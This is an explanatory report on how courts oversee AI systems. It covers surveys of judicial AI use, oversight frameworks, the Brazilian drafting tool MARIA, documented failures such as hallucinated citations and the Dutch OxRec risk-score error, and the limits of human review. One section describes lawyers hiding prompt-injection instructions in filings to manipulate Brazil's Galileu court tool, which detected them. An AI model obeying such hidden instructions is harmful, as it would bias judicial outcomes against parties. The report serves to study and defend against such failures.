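# Human oversight and monitoring of AI systems used in court proceedings

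## What AI do courts use, and what does it mean to oversee it?

Courts in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe hearings, translate judgments, search case law, summarise files and draft text for judges. Judicial AI means any AI system that judges, court staff or a court administration use in handling cases. It does not include a chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief. Human oversight of judicial AI means noticing that a system has gone wrong, or is about to, and acting on it. This includes both a clerk correcting one bad draft and a court administration switching a system off.

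### The kinds of system in use

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public list of court technology. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools on the list, 51 of them added in 2025. The older entries are mostly ordinary digitalisation rather than AI, but the new ones lean heavily towards language models. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), which shows the list as of February 2026, has 70 systems under decision support, 43 under triage and allocation, 37 under document search and only four under prediction of outcomes. These figures are rough because the categories overlap and some countries list each module of a large system separately.

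The most basic uses are transcription and translation. Egypt's courts have automated transcription, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, and the law firm Burges Salmon lists translation as a use at the Supreme Court of India. Spain's justice ministry offers a search tool that finds the references to legislation in a document and links each one to the official gazette. Switzerland's Chat-TF helps with summarising. It removes the names from a request, sends the rest to an outside chatbot and puts the names back into the answer. Drafting tools, such as MARIA at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, go further and propose text for the court's own documents.

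The remaining two kinds are risk scoring and case allocation. Risk scoring estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial American product. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing, within limits. Case allocation assigns cases to judges. Poland's automated allocation system has faced a legal challenge over opacity, errors and the potential for manipulation, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals*.

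CEPEJ has received no reports of fully automated decision-making without human supervision. It also found that countries have no systematic way to collect data on how AI tools affect the courts that adopt them. AI reportedly speeds up legal work, but CEPEJ knows of no evidence so far that it makes decisions fairer or more accurate.

### How many judges use it

In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, surveyed people who work in justice systems. Fortune (2024) reported that 44% of respondents used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

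*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for federal judges in the United States. Its questionnaire went to a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738 in December 2025, and 112 responded. More than 60% of these judges had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Legal research was the most common purpose (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Two of 110 judges (1.8%) said they used AI to make decisions, and the same share used it to draft documents filed in cases.

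Fifteen judges in the survey said they used one of the named tools, then two questions later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges made a mistake or rarely use the tools. The judges may also no longer recognise AI built into a familiar legal database as AI, in which case nobody will think to check it or report its faults.

The same survey shows that many judges only loosely manage their staff's use of AI. About a third permit AI use in chambers and a fifth formally prohibit it, while 24.1% have no official policy. A few did not know whether their staff used AI. One judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Most judges (61.1%) either had not been offered training by the court administration or were unsure whether they had. The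 percentages are approximate because the response rate was 22.3%, only six appeals judges responded, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) include an October 2025 survey of European states, which 33 answered. About 46% confirmed that their courts use generative AI, which produces new text or images. Most of these states had off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot, and about half had custom-built tools.

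### Who oversees what

The judge is responsible for the decision. Clerks and registry staff are often the first to use the AI system and the most familiar with how it behaves. The court administration chooses the system, pays for it and sets the rules for its use. This usually makes the court the deployer, meaning the body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider is the body that develops the system or puts it on the market under its name. The parties to the case are affected by the result and usually see the least of the process behind it.

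In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from outside the law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for it. They judge oversight effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. "Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the job, trained a person to do it and fitted it into the organisation. A policy stating that a human remains responsible does none of these things. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

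They divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight stops or corrects single outputs before they do damage. In a court, its main form is output review, in which a person checks a single AI output before anyone uses it in a case. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and leads to bigger repairs, such as retraining the system or changing the task. It relies on system monitoring, which means measuring how a system performs across many cases while it is in use. For example, if a transcription system garbles one regional accent, each judge sees one odd transcript, and only someone comparing hundreds of them will see the pattern. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. One important tool for this is the audit, a periodic, documented examination of a system against set criteria by someone other than its daily users.

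The layers describe roles, so one person can fill several. They also depend on each other. A clerk who spots a recurring error can correct the draft on the screen but cannot fix the system, so the clerk has to file a fault report. A fault report is a notice to a responsible body about an error, a bias or a security weakness.

Gaube and colleagues also list the conditions for oversight to work. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. A judge who checks a transcript without access to the recording lacks the relevant information, however carefully they read it. The framework's template has been tried in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not yet in courts, though the definition explicitly covers judicial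 decisions.

### What oversight has to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. CEPEJ describes a judicial version, the "bubble effect", in which a judge who is impressed by a system's speed and apparent accuracy stops consulting the original case-law databases and the underlying documents. Output review is vulnerable to this because the reviewer may come to trust the tool too much.

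Drift is a change in a system's performance after deployment, caused by changes in the cases, the law or the software. It can happen without anyone at the court changing the system. For example, Brazil's National Council of Justice recommended a new standard format for case summaries in August 2024. A drafting tool built for the old format would immediately have performed worse, even if its code had not changed.

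A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone manipulate a system or causes it to leak data. CEPEJ warns of parties who hide instructions in their filings, in invisible or microscopic text that a human reader misses but an AI tool processes. Leaks can come from "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of commercial tools by people inside the court. An official, secured product helps prevent leaks but does little to prevent mistakes. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence* reports that in April 2026 Copilot, running in a secure institutional environment in Italy, listed a nonexistent municipality while cataloguing real estate.

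Logs and registers help people trace such problems. A log is an automatic record of when a system was used, which version was used, and what result it gave. If the version is missing, a court that discovers a fault cannot tell which cases it affected. A register is a published list of the AI systems that courts use, so outsiders can find out that a system is in use and ask about it.

### One drafting tool from purchase to retirement

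MARIA illustrates when each form of oversight applies during a system's life. Among other tasks, it drafts the *ementa*, the official headnote of a Brazilian judgment, which summarizes the case, the legal question, the reasons and the outcome. Lawyers often cite the headnote instead of the full text, so a mistake in it can be widely repeated.

The first stage is procurement. The court's own staff developed the headnote function and integrated it into the court's electronic case system, according to Correio da Manhã (2024). The function uses an outside language model, Google's Gemini. In *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Burgos (2026) reports, citing a member of the court's AI unit, that the court chose Gemini largely because Google agreed not to retain the court's data. Courts can also use procurement to secure the means for later oversight.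 CEPEJ recommends that contracts require regular security audits and incident procedures, and that they ban retraining models with court data unless the court expressly authorises it.

The next step should be a pilot. CEPEJ advises courts to begin with administrative tasks and to move to advanced functions only after a positive evaluation and with a plan for rolling back. Burgos's study shows what a pilot evaluation of a drafting tool could look like. It covers 17 constitutional cases from the months before MARIA's launch, all with published headnotes written by humans. Burgos had MARIA write its own headnotes and graded both sets on ten criteria, from fidelity to the judgment to clarity of style. MARIA did about as well as the human drafters on fidelity, with one factual invention in the 17 cases. Its recurring weaknesses were in communication, and Burgos concluded that human review before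 publication should stay mandatory. The sample is small and covers one type of case. The study was also late for a pilot, because MARIA generated these texts in October 2025, ten months after the court had put it into service.

The court launched MARIA on 16 December 2024, and staff and justices have checked and adjusted each draft since then. The developers made the drafts long because they thought a reviewer could delete surplus text more easily than supply what is missing. For headnotes, however, MARIA receives only the lead opinion and some catalogue data. If a fact appears only elsewhere in the file, the reviewer has to know it and add it.

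Updates followed, including a grammar checker and a search for related precedents in 2025. Staff report failures to the AI unit, which then edits the fixed instructions that MARIA sends to Gemini. The system does not learn from reviewers' corrections. Since all chambers share the same instructions, an edit that solves one chamber's problem also changes every other chamber's drafts, and a new version of Gemini could also change them all. System monitoring should catch such effects, but MARIA has it only in part. The unit tracks response times, generation errors and indicators of text quality, but Burgos found no metric for whether the headnotes are legally adequate. Burgos's evaluation comes close to an audit, with set criteria and documented results, but it was a single academic study and Burgos had no power to order changes.

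MARIA was still in full operation in 2026, so its retirement lies ahead. CEPEJ wants courts to remain able to change providers without losing functions, and to return to their previous systems if generative AI does not objectively improve their services. Returning is difficult if staff have lost the skills they used before. Some of the American judges surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues worried about losing skills, and a court whose clerks no longer write headnotes from scratch will find it harder to go back. Courts also have to keep the logs after a system is retired, because the judgments will outlast it.

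### What sets courts apart

A hospital or a bank could adopt the three layers almost unchanged, but courts have features that make this harder, most obviously judicial independence. When a court acts in its judicial capacity, deciding cases rather than running its administration, nobody may tell it what to conclude. CEPEJ therefore holds that AI suggestions never bind judges, and that judges may decline to receive them and need not justify departing from them. Monitoring can conflict with this independence. Other organisations routinely count how often users overrule a system to measure its quality, but a judge who knows that the court's administration keeps such a count may feel pressure to agree with it.

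Judges also have to give reasons. Parties can reconstruct and contest a human judge's reasoning, but Burgos writes that the internal workings of a language model are neither transparent nor auditable. A fluent paragraph from a drafting tool can therefore look like a judge's reasoning when no judge has reasoned that way. CEPEJ takes the strict position that courts should use only models that reveal their internal decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with the general-purpose chatbots that its own survey found in European courts. Its other demand is more practical: parties should be able to learn which parts of a decision AI assisted.

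In many legal systems judges also deliberate in secret. A detailed log of a judge's questions to an AI system is very useful to an auditor, but it may reveal what the judge was thinking before the decision. Most legal systems also reopen a judgment only on narrow grounds once the time for appeal has passed. A manufacturer can recall a faulty product, but a court that discovers in June that its translation system was unreliable in January may be unable to reopen some of the affected judgments. This makes checks before the decision more valuable in courts than in most other places.

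### What UNESCO and the Victorian commission recommend

UNESCO published its Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals in December 2025. They contain 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and auditability, according to Digital Watch. The recommendations are for both judicial organisations and individual judges, and cover procurement, design, deployment and continuing evaluation, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. They also call for a clear allocation of responsibilities at each stage. Judicial authorities should periodically assess how their members use AI to find good practice, prevent misuse and detect harm, according to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a note by the law firm Marval. These assessments are sensible because many American judges have no AI policy for their chambers or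 do not know how their clerks use it.

In February 2026, the Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the government of the Australian state of Victoria, recommended that courts and tribunals have human oversight that addresses bias, reliability and accuracy (Principle 8). Under this principle, courts should evaluate and test a system before use, then continue to monitor it, assess it and check its compliance. The Commission put more emphasis on continuing evaluation after several participants in its consultation called for ongoing monitoring and one called for independent audits. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, Principle 8 covers the systemic and compliance layers of oversight as well as real-time review.

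Under Principle 8, the level of oversight depends on what the system does and on the risks in its context. The European Union's AI Act similarly reserves its stricter duties for a class of high-risk systems. A court applying Principle 8 would have to decide for itself how much more oversight a tool that proposes legal reasoning needs than one that transcribes hearings.

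## What has gone wrong after deployment, and what happened to the affected cases?

A court can usually correct an AI error while the case is still open, but correction after a final judgment is slow and sometimes impossible. Documented failures range from an American order that a judge replaced after three days to a Dutch risk tool that gave wrong scores for about seven years. The authorities have not re-examined the cases affected by those scores.

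### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about mistakes in it. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the mistakes in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they say they never made, quoted passages that do not appear in the cited decisions, and misreported the outcomes of some cited cases.

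Neals withdrew the opinion. In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against a chambers policy, which he had communicated only orally until then. An early draft then went onto the docket, the court's public record of the case, without the usual rounds of review.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued the second order on 20 July 2025. It temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. One of his law clerks had drafted it with Perplexity, an AI search tool, using public documents from the docket. The defendants asked the court to clarify or correct the order, and Wingate replaced it on 23 July. Wingate (2025) said that an early draft had gone out without review, an explanation that matches Neals's almost word for word in places. He called the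 cause "a lapse in human oversight".

If these accounts are right, the errors went uncaught because no one reviewed the output. The judges' own letters are the only evidence for this. Neals has since put his AI policy in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft independently, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final version.

The orders were easy to correct because neither had ended its case, and a federal judge can revise an interim order at any time before final judgment. Both judges removed the faulty originals from public view, and Grassley asked them to restore the originals to preserve a transparent history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate refused. He and Neals worried that people, especially those without a lawyer, might cite a flawed order in later cases. The clerks' offices keep copies, and a footnote in Neals's final opinion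 records that a preliminary draft had gone out by mistake, but removing the originals from public view makes it harder to study how such errors get through. Leaving them on the docket with a clear "withdrawn" label would have preserved the history and warned people not to cite them.

### Invented cases in a Georgia divorce

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a wife asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that a published notice had not been a proper way to inform her of the proceedings. *Georgia court confronts lawyers' apparent use of AI* (Freed, 2025) reports that her husband's lawyer opposed the request by citing cases that do not exist, and that the court relied on two of them, which it copied into its order denying the request. Nothing suggests that the court itself used AI.

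The order then stood for at least eleven months. In *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), the Court of Appeals of Georgia agreed on 18 July 2024 to hear the wife's case. On 30 June 2025, Watkins (2025), writing for that court in *Shahid v. Esaam*, vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and imposed a penalty for a frivolous motion. If the wife had lacked the money or patience to appeal, an order based on invented law would have kept her divorce closed.

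### A conviction in Argentina, annulled and then restored

In Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, a judge convicted a man of robbery on 4 June 2025 and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The man appealed on grounds that had nothing to do with AI. In the judgment, the appeal judges found a stray sentence just above the section on the defence's objections to the evidence. It presented a re-edited point IV, without citations and "ready to copy and paste". The appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, treated this as objective proof that the judge had used a generative AI assistant (*Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025). On 15 October it annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial.

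Chubut allows its judges to use such tools under binding rules, which require them to anonymise data, keep effective control and review the result critically. The appeal judges concluded that the trial judge had not followed these rules. They held that nobody could verify how the judgment's reasoning was produced, even if it looked well reasoned.

Prosecutors appealed the annulment, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it, though press coverage often leaves this out. The court held in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* that breaking the AI rules does not by itself void a judgment. A court may annul only if the irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The rules still bind judges as a duty of office, and the AI Incident Database's *Argentine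 Court Reportedly Annuls Criminal Conviction After Judge Allegedly Used ChatGPT* mentions an ethics investigation. The man's original appeal went back to a new panel, which must decide it on the grounds he first raised.

The highest court reasoned that appeals test the reasons a judge gives, not how the judge reached them. Deliberation is secret, so a judge need not account for the materials used or discarded. This is partly convincing, because a party can attack a false or illogical passage without knowing who or what wrote it. But to prove that AI caused concrete harm, a party may need to know what the judge asked the tool and what it produced, and the ruling lets the judge keep that secret. The stray sentence was next to the passage rejecting the defence's evidence objections, an important part of a robbery judgment.

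A Colombian defendant had more success. El Cronista reports that before his trial had finished, his lawyers found a draft conviction in the digital case file that included an 18-year sentence and showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court intervened to protect his rights to due process and an impartial trial. The harm was easier to show in his case because a conviction drafted before closing arguments is objectionable whether or not AI wrote it.

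### Hidden instructions in Brazilian court filings

In Georgia, a filing introduced false material into a court order, apparently because a lawyer was careless. Lawyers in Brazil have done something similar on purpose using prompt injection, the hidden instructions that CEPEJ warns about.

The attempted manipulation targeted Galileu, an AI tool that a regional labour court in southern Brazil developed and the labour courts' national council then adopted nationwide. In May 2026 Galileu processed a worker's claim filed in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, and alerted the judge to the attempt, according to the court notice reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026). The OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) records that the judge fined two lawyers. According to a commentary published by OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso,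 he then partly upheld the claim, which the employer had failed to defend. This meant that no opposing lawyer was there to read the petition closely.

A second attempt followed within two months. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes a lawyer in Salvador, Bahia, whose filing also contained a hidden instruction for Galileu. Galileu again detected the instruction, and the labour court sanctioned the lawyer.

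Both attempts failed, which is probably why they are public. A successful instruction might only make a summary or draft slightly favour one side, and the judge would have no obvious reason to look for it. The two detected attempts show that the vulnerability is real and that lawyers try to exploit it, but they don't show how often Galileu fails to detect one. Labour courts across Brazil share the tool, so an instruction that gets past it in one court could work in the others.

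### OxRec: about seven years of wrong risk scores

The longest-running failure involved the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), which is not a language model. It uses thirteen characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend within two years, and gives the result as a percentage and a category of low, medium or high. The Dutch probation service, which consists of three organisations, has used OxRec since 2018 to prepare advice for prosecutors and judges. It ran the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The court does not deploy the tool, but the score reaches the courtroom because it appears in every advice report.

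In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the software. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, concludes that the probation service had never applied OxRec correctly. The main fault was that the programmers had swapped the formulas for people who had been in detention and people who had not, so the tool understated the risk for the first group and overstated it for the second. The software also gave drug problems too little weight in predicting general reoffending, using 0.512 instead of the published model's 0.571.

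For people detained for less than six months, another mistake happened to cancel out the swap. The software treated them as if they had not been detained at all, so the swap gave them the right formula. Correcting only the swap would have moved this group to the wrong formula, which illustrates why the inspectorate wants the service to verify the software after every change.

The inspectorate estimated the effect by running a computer simulation of every possible combination of answers, with and without the faults. For general reoffending, 14.4% of the results fell into a category that was too low and 6.7% into one that was too high, about 21% in total. For violent reoffending, the total was about 6%. The percentage score was always wrong, but often not by enough to change the category. For example, a true score of 37% reported as 35% is medium either way. For general reoffending, scores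 that were too low were off by about five percentage points on average, and scores that were too high by about six.

These figures describe the tool, not a count of people, because real defendants are not spread evenly over all possible answers. In its press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) rounded the share up to about a quarter of the recommendations, and a member of parliament repeated that number. Even if the real rate were only a quarter of the simulated 21%, the tool would have put more than 2,000 assessments a year in the wrong category.

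The simulation also covered two problems with the method. The probation service left out migration background, because using it would discriminate directly, but did not retrain the model without it. Instead, everyone received 30.75% of the weight for that factor, the share of Swedish prisoners in the original data who had a migration background. The software also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with such an illness scored too low.

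The inspectorate and OxRec's developer, Seena Fazel, disagree about how much the model's Swedish origin matters. The inspectorate criticised the service for relying on data from prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. Fazel told NL Times (2026) that this was incorrect, because researchers had revised the model for the Dutch population and published the results. Both have a point, because the revision lowered everyone's scores in the same way, after a Dutch test had shown them to be too high, but kept the Swedish weights for the individual factors. The test also showed that OxRec was worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders in the Netherlands than in Sweden. In randomly chosen pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the reoffender had the higher score 75% of the time in Sweden and 68% in the Netherlands, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

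In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch law professor, had already warned that one of the thirteen characteristics, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could stand in for ethnicity. The probation service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score had minimal impact. The inspectorate countered that if the score adds so little, the risk of discrimination is hard to justify. It found that the service had done nothing in five years to prevent, measure or reduce such discrimination.

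The service also argued that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate disagreed and considers it a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the dispute to ask where classical statistics ends and AI begins. The classification made no difference to the people scored, because a swapped formula does the same damage whether or not the system counts as AI.

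### Slow to stop, and no review of past cases

The inspectorate told the heads of the three probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. According to the government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. Instead of using the score, staff now have a colleague check their advice. The aim is to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements.

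In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked why the service had not paused OxRec sooner. The state secretary for justice answered that the service first had to agree on new working methods for a large number of staff, and that an earlier pause had not seemed possible. That may be true, but it also means that OxRec stayed in use for about seven months after its users' managers had learned that it was faulty, and that the service had no fallback ready.

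The ministry says nobody can now establish whether the errors led to different advice in past cases, let alone different sentences, because advice always rests on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed afterwards. The state secretary also answered "no" when asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received too heavy a punishment because of the scores (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*). Her answer is weak reassurance, since she referred back to the same letter that explains why such cases cannot be established.

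There is some evidence that the score influenced staff. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, their final risk judgement matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases, though some of these would have matched anyway. Staff saw the score just before they entered their judgement, and a training podcast had compared unaided judgement to tossing a coin. The inspectorate also found 97 published court decisions that mention an OxRec assessment, but it did not study how much weight the judges gave it.

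### Why a fault in a shared tool is different

When Judge Neals's intern relied on ChatGPT, the damage was limited to one opinion. OxRec's swapped formula affected every assessment, making the same mistake about the same kind of person and skewing results for whole groups in the same direction. Human misjudgements also add up, but they tend to vary from person to person.

An error in a risk score is also harder to spot than a false citation. A lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up, and in New Jersey the other side did so within about three weeks. A reoffending risk of 34% does not look wrong, even when it should have been 39%. To catch the error, a defence lawyer would have needed the client's thirteen answers, the scientific article containing the formula and a reason to redo the calculation. OxRec's formula was public, but the fault was in the service's own software, and no one outside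 the service had compared the two.

The usual remedies may also fail, because a second opinion helps only if it is independent of the first. An appeal court reads the same probation report as the trial court, and if it orders a new one, the same software produces the new score.

A shared fault is easier to deal with in one respect. The inspectorate could test OxRec on every possible combination of answers, which no one can do with a judge, and one software correction fixed the formulas for all future cases. This works because OxRec always gives the same result for the same answers. A language model may word its answer differently each time, and its provider may have replaced the version a court used last year, so the court would depend on its logs.

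### What it takes to reopen decided cases

The first step is to identify the affected cases. None of the failures described here came to light through logs, although logs are the obvious way to find such cases. In Chubut, the only trace was a sentence that the judge forgot to delete. Cases involving OxRec are much easier to trace because every advice report contains the score. Searching published judgments would miss most of them, since Dutch courts publish only a portion of their decisions and many may not mention the tool.

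The Dutch authorities could also do more to identify the affected cases. The inspectorate noted that the service could have retrained OxRec with the data it had collected since 2018. If those data include the answers for each person, the service could recalculate the scores with the corrected formula and list everyone whose category changes. This would narrow tens of thousands of assessments a year to those worth reviewing, although it would not show what a probation officer would have advised. The ministry's response does not propose this recalculation.

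Someone then has to tell the people affected. Most will not find out on their own, and a person who served a sentence years ago may have moved, may distrust letters from the authorities or may not understand what the letter offers. The ministry's plans for OxRec do not include notifying anyone.

Finally, there must be a legal ground, which is particularly hard to establish for a wrong risk score. Under Article 457 of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure, a new fact can reopen a final conviction if it raises a serious suspicion that the trial would have ended in acquittal, no punishment, a bar on prosecution or conviction under a lighter provision. The prospect of a shorter sentence under the same provision is not enough. A wrong OxRec score mostly affects the sentence and its conditions, so even a person who could prove its influence would probably not qualify. Chubut's requirement of concrete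 harm is a similar obstacle, although that case was still on appeal.

The largest comparable review concerned Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts drug laboratory from 2003 to 2012. She had reported some samples as drugs without testing them and had tampered with others. The affected cases could be traced because her name was on the drug certificates, but a state review still took until August 2013 to list about 40,000 people whose samples she might have handled. In *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), the state's highest court eased the burden of proof for defendants who had pleaded guilty. Courts had to presume misconduct if Dookhan had signed the certificate, but defendants still had to show that they probably would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about it.

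Even so, case-by-case review was too slow. By January 2017 more than 20,000 people still had convictions that relied on Dookhan's work. Prosecutors had sent them letters, but in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* the court found the letters wholly inadequate. It declined to throw out all the convictions at once, but gave prosecutors 90 days to decide which cases to drop and required better letters and access to a lawyer for everyone else. In April 2017, almost five years after the laboratory had closed, prosecutors dropped 21,587 cases. Many of the defendants had long since served their sentences.

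The comparison is limited because a drug certificate proves an element of the crime, whereas a risk score is one consideration among several. Dismissing every case in which OxRec played a part would therefore make little sense. But in *Scott*, no one could say for certain what Dookhan had done with each sample, and the court adopted a presumption so that this uncertainty would not count against the defendants. The Dutch ministry treats the same difficulty as a reason to go no further.

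There are good reasons to keep judgments final. Victims and winning parties need to rely on them, witnesses forget, and courts that rehear thousands of old cases have less time for new ones. Reopening cases would also correct OxRec's errors unevenly. In the simulation for general reoffending, the tool placed people in too low a risk category about twice as often as in too high a one, but only those placed too high have a reason to ask for a review, and states can rarely reopen a final sentence because it was too light. The case for review is strongest for people who are still in prison or under supervision partly because of a faulty score, since a correction can still affect their situation.

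| System | Error | How long it lasted | Who noticed | What happened to the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, federal court in New Jersey | False quotations and misreported outcomes | About three weeks | Defendants' lawyers | Judge withdrew the opinion and issued a new one |
| Perplexity, federal court in Mississippi | Inaccuracies in a restraining order | Three days | Defendants | Judge replaced the order |
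| Lawyer's apparent use of AI, Georgia | Two invented cases in a trial order | At least eleven months | Came to light on appeal | Appeal court vacated the order and required a new hearing |
| Generative AI assistant, Chubut | Leftover chatbot sentence in a conviction | Four months | Appeal judges | Appeal court annulled the conviction; highest court reversed this and sent the appeal to a new panel |
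| Galileu, Brazilian labour courts | Hidden instructions in two filings | Caught during processing | The tool's own check | Courts sanctioned the lawyers; the judge in Pará still decided the claim |
| OxRec, Dutch probation service | Swapped formulas, a wrong weight and missing factors | 2018 to autumn 2025 for the swap; paused in February 2026 | Justice inspectorate | No review of past cases |

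## Can a judge catch the errors by checking each output?

After withdrawing his faulty order, Judge Wingate had a second clerk check every draft. Most court policies on AI also rely on people reviewing the output. New York's court system, for example, advises judges to check AI output independently before relying on it, according to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026). Such review catches many errors, but it is much less effective at catching omissions and wrong numbers that look plausible. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, found no body of evidence on how often reviewers of legal AI catch its mistakes.

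### What a catch rate means

Suppose a court uses 10,000 AI outputs a year and 300 of them (3%) contain a material error, one that could affect the case. If reviewers catch 70% of these errors, 90 get through, and if they catch 40%, 180 do. These figures are illustrative, and the real error rate depends on the tool and the task. In one study that Williams cites, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, though vendors have updated their products since.

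If two reviewers each catch 70% of the 300 errors and their misses are unrelated, together they would miss 27. If both tend to overlook the same errors, the second reviewer catches far fewer of those the first missed.

Judges can catch some errors by checking each output, but there is good reason to expect that they will miss others. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which appear in the text, from errors of omission, where something is missing from it. A reviewer can find an invented citation or a misquoted witness by checking the sources. But if a draft leaves out a controlling precedent or an important fact, the text gives no sign of the gap, and the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was meant to save.

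Suppose that 200 of the 300 errors in this illustration are errors of commission and 100 are omissions. If reviewers catch 95% of the errors of commission but only 10% of the omissions, they catch 200 errors in all, a respectable 67%. But 90 of the 100 errors they miss are omissions.

Reviewers also sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. If they do this to 5% of the 9,700 correct outputs, they introduce 485 errors, more than twice the 210 they remove by catching 70% of the existing errors. A court that counted only the errors caught would think its review was working well.

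### Kentucky's judges and the risk score

Much of the older evidence comes from risk scores, because researchers can compare the recommendation with what the judge did. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk assessment before setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

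In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges changed their bail practice markedly when a law required them to consider a risk assessment tool, but pretrial releases rose only a little, and over time judges returned to their old habits. Automation bias cannot explain this return, since the judges came to follow the tool less. It is also poor evidence of good oversight, because a judge who catches errors departs from the tool in the cases it gets wrong, and Kentucky's judges seem to have resumed their earlier practice.

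Judges' overrides also added a racial disparity. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) compared Black and white defendants with similar scores and found that judges were more likely to override the default of release for Black defendants with a moderate score. Part of this gap came from differences between judges, because those in whiter counties followed the new default more closely.

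Ben Green and Yiling Chen found something similar in an experiment with laypeople. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in that experiment followed an algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people accept the advice that fits what they already believe.

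In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and, drawing on such findings, argued that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, before putting it into use.

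Few courts could meet that demand today. Williams read the rules and guidance that apply in New York's courts and found that they repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that do not exist. The authorities instead prescribe training, checklists and human review. Even clear instructions can fail. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing material invented by AI.

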